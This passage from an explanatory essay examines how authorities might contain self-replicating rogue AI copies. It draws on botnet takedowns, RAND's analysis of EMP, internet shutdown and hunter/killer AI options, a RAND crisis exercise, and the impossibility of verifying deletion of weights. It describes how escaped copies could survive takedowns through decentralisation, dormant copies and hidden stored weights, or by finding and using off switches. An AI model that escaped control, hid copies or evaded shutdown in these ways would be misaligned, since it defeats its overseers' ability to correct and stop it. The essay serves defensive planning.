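Botnets are the closest precedent. Police can't visit millions of homes, so they usually go after the servers that send infected devices their instructions. On March 19, 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and virtual servers that Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets relied on, while Canadian and German police acted against the people running them. In its announcement, the U.S. Justice Department said the aim was to disrupt the botnets' communications and prevent further infections and attacks. It didn't mention removing malware from any of the three million infected devices.

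The seizure weakened Aisuru but did not shut it down. The security company Bitsight had been recording about 1,559 attack commands a day, according to its *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?*. It then recorded none until mid-April, when Aisuru returned at an average of 521 a day, about a third of its former rate. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) reports that Aisuru had also gone quiet in September 2024, after researchers exposed it, and returned in new versions that October and November.

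Kimwolf also has a new version that no longer depends on domain names authorities can seize. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that this version was already active in February, so somebody had prepared for a takedown before it came. Police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in May, but it is unclear whether the people behind the original version also made the new one.

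Sality, another botnet, passed instructions directly between infected computers, so it had no central server to seize. It infected more than 11 million devices in 23 years, according to CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners cut the operator off from the machines that were still infected, which numbered over 15,000 according to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure*. CrowdStrike says the operator can't get them back. The malware stays on each machine until someone removes it, and internet providers and incident-response teams have been asked to help, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

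In May, CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, took down Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers. Earlier reports had called its infrastructure unkillable, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*. Glassworm had four separate control channels, and CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* says the partners hit all four at the same time. If they had cut one at a time, the operators could have used the others to set up replacements.

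Authorities sometimes clean infected devices themselves. In August 2023 the FBI took over the control system of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, and used it to send out a program that removed the malware. By December, criminals were distributing a new version of Qakbot.

### What carries over to a model with no central server

All of these operations separated devices from the people giving them orders, which leaves a hacked TV box mostly harmless. A copy of a model with its own weights and harness doesn't need orders, so it would keep running after defenders cut it off from other copies, and it could look for new machines as long as it had any connection. There would also be no operator to arrest. The FBI could clean up Qakbot remotely only because the infected computers obeyed a control system that it had taken over, and independent copies would have no such system.

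Takedowns would work much better against copies that consist only of a harness, like most of those the experimental AI worm made. Disconnecting the few GPU machines they relied on would have much the same effect as seizing a botnet's command servers.

Experts disagreed about Anthropic's argument that a replicator with no central point would be hard to shut down. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver said such a system might be difficult to contain. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

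Sality gives both of them some support. It had no central server, which protected it for 23 years, and Europol traces the work behind the takedown back to 2017. But defenders did eventually take it down, by exploiting a weakness in how its machines communicated, according to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than 20 Years*. Another network might not have that weakness. Copies of a model that worked together would also need some way to communicate, and defenders could look for weaknesses in it. Copies that never contacted one another would avoid that risk, but they couldn't share what they learned or warn each other of a takedown.

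The biggest difference from a botnet is that a model needs more capable hardware, which helps defenders. A router or webcam can run ordinary malware but can't hold a 27B model, so defenders looking for whole copies could ignore nearly all the devices that botnets use. They would need to check TV boxes only in case a group of them was running one model together.

Replacing lost machines would also be harder. Aisuru's operators were able to bring 123 new server addresses into use in the week of March 24 because a command server can be a cheap virtual machine. Renting 123 H100s would cost about $8,700 a day. A model that hacked its hosts instead would have to find 123 more vulnerable machines with enough memory, just after their owners had heard about the attack.

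### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assumed a much worse case, in which an AI had spread around the world, could survive without people to maintain it, and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examined three responses that the United States could in theory carry out quickly and alone. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people often suggest such "wild options" without considering whether they would work.

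A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an **electromagnetic pulse**, whose brief, intense electric field induces damaging voltages in wires and circuits. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. The pulse could destroy computers, communications equipment and parts of the power grid.

Vermeer doubts that an electromagnetic pulse would reliably destroy the right computers. A windowless, metal-clad building weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the voltage in the same wire to 50 volts, and data centres may be better shielded than homes. A bigger bomb would help little, because the peak field stops rising above a certain explosive yield. Each explosion would produce a field of more than 75% of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land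 at that strength would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosion for an attack and retaliate. If the AI recovered from backups or shielded machines, people would already have destroyed the equipment they needed to fight it.

**An internet shutdown.** This would aim to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

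- The largest network operators could stop announcing routes to their networks, which would make most of the internet unreachable. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all of them would have to act together.
- The organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory could switch it off. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. But many servers keep their own copies of the directory, which would work for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses without it.
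- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. More than a thousand exchanges, many private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and the people trying to coordinate the response. Copies of the model already installed would keep running, so someone would still have to find them without using the internet.

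Even a partial shutdown would hinder large models more than small ones, because larger weights take much longer to send over whatever slow connections survive. Copies could still exchange messages easily, since these are just text.

Vermeer's third option is to use AI against the rogue AI, and it has two versions. "Digital vermin" would be self-copying programs that use up computing power wherever the rogue AI runs. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Both would need to be good at hacking and able to compete with an opponent that adapts.

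The hunter would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer worries that the necessary restrictions would make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. The vermin could have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The side effects have a small-scale precedent in Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed the missing security patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

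Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative. Their main advantage is hardware, since defenders could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. That advantage could be very large, since Anthropic equates a botnet the size of Kimwolf with only about 40 H100s.

He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries in advance. His argument is persuasive for the case he chose. But he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better when authorities know where the AI is running. His pessimism therefore applies much less to a few hundred copies on rented GPUs.

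President Trump hinted in September that the technology for an AI kill switch exists, saying "we always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). A switch at a developer or cloud company could be useful, but Vermeer's paper gives no reason to expect one that works on copies everywhere.

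### Who gets the blame?

A government has to decide what it is dealing with before it shuts anything down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND tested this in a simulated crisis, run four times from spring 2025 with 50 participants in total. The participants played senior American officials advising the president. They learned that a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, robots, water systems and power supplies, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible.

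The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so acting on a wrong guess could ruin its chance of responding correctly.

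In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide. Many thought an effective response might now be nearly impossible. Players discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, a way to communicate that the AI couldn't have compromised, and a back channel to China set up in advance.

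Some steps made sense no matter who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These steps are the easiest to prepare now.

RAND's exercise is better evidence about how officials might decide than about what a rogue AI could do, because RAND wrote the AI's success into the scenario. About two-thirds of the participants, though, were analysts rather than current or former officials. A week of uncertainty is still realistic, since OpenAI took about that long to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, even with its own records to search. Investigators would have much less evidence if an open-weight model were running on hacked servers.

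### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

An inspector can identify a copy of a model by comparing its weights with the original's. Showing that no copy exists would mean checking every place where one could be. Kimi K3's weights fit on a pocket-sized 2 TB drive, which uses no power while unplugged, so the power use and network traffic that reveal a running copy don't help to find a stored one.

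Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, even for a model that never left its developer. Training normally puts copies on many chips and saves many checkpoints. OpenAI overlooked one such checkpoint when it shut down its research models in July. A developer might also keep a copy on purpose, because a very capable model is valuable. Even a country that had deleted every copy would struggle to convince its rivals that it had.

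Companies can lose track of running agents too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents an organisation believes it has retired could keep running as a "shadow population". If these agents spread across other organisations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down.

If only a few people have received a model's weights, authorities may be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though Barnett says it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it.

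Deleting every copy of an open-weight model would also take it away from legitimate users. A hospital's server, for example, may hold weights identical to the rogue AI's. The rogue copies differ because they are running outside anyone's control, with their own harness, instructions and notes. It makes more sense to shut down those running copies, while accepting that somebody could start the same model again.

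### Removing every copy, or keeping the rest small?

If a clean-up misses a few copies and they can spread again, it only delays the model's recovery. The table shows how long a population of 1,000 copies would take to return to that size, assuming the survivors double at a steady rate.

| Share removed | Copies left | Back to 1,000 if they double every 3 days | Back to 1,000 if they double every 30 days |
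|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 99% | 10 | 20 days | 199 days |
| 99.9% | 1 | 30 days | 299 days |

Removing 99.9% of the copies instead of 99% delays their return to the original number by only ten more days if they double every three days, but by more than three months if they double every 30 days. Slowing their growth, for example by patching servers or making GPUs harder to rent, therefore makes the effect of each clean-up last longer.

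As in the earlier growth equation, the copies die out if the fraction h that defenders remove each day is greater than g, the number of new copies each one makes per day. The time for N copies to dwindle to about one is then roughly:

time = ln(N) ÷ (h − g)

If the copies would double every 30 days when left alone (g is about 0.023) and each lasts ten days on average (h is 0.1), a thousand copies would shrink to about one in 90 days. The last few would probably take much longer to remove, because defenders would find the poorly hidden copies first, and one on a forgotten gaming PC might last until the PC broke.

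Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. A contained AI may still exist, but it can't operate freely. He warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that authorities who relax containment before removing the threat would face the same threat again. In the catastrophes he considers, containment could mean shutting down networks or power supplies, which no country could keep up for long.

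Weaker models would warrant milder measures, which could stay in place for years. Patching servers, checking the identity of cloud customers and stopping payment fraud would be worthwhile even if no AI had escaped. Chip tracking is harder to justify if no model has escaped, but it could help keep the remaining copies away from large clusters. Governments already tolerate weakened botnets in a similar way. The Aisuru botnet, at a third of its former strength, is still a nuisance but a much smaller one.

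How much harm the remaining copies could do depends on their hardware. A thousand copies, each spread across 15 TV boxes, would together generate about 34 million tokens a day. Seven H100s, each running a 27B model for a single session, could generate about as much, and anyone could rent them for around $500 a day. Without money or better machines, the thousand copies would have trouble competing with ordinary criminals who use AI.

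That limit would weaken over time, as better models became available for the same hardware. Defenders would get better models too, but owners who never update their devices wouldn't benefit much. Keeping the remainder small would therefore take continuing work, and controls that were enough in 2026 might not be enough in 2028.

Keeping the remaining copies small and short of resources would be a poor strategy against a model that could cause a catastrophe from a single machine. Slow hardware limits how many websites a model can attack in a day, but it offers less protection if one success, such as a usable design for a biological weapon, would be enough. Barnett notes that some models able to replicate might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. The strategy is reasonable for those models. If a single copy could do such harm, the only dependable protection is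 to stop the model from escaping.
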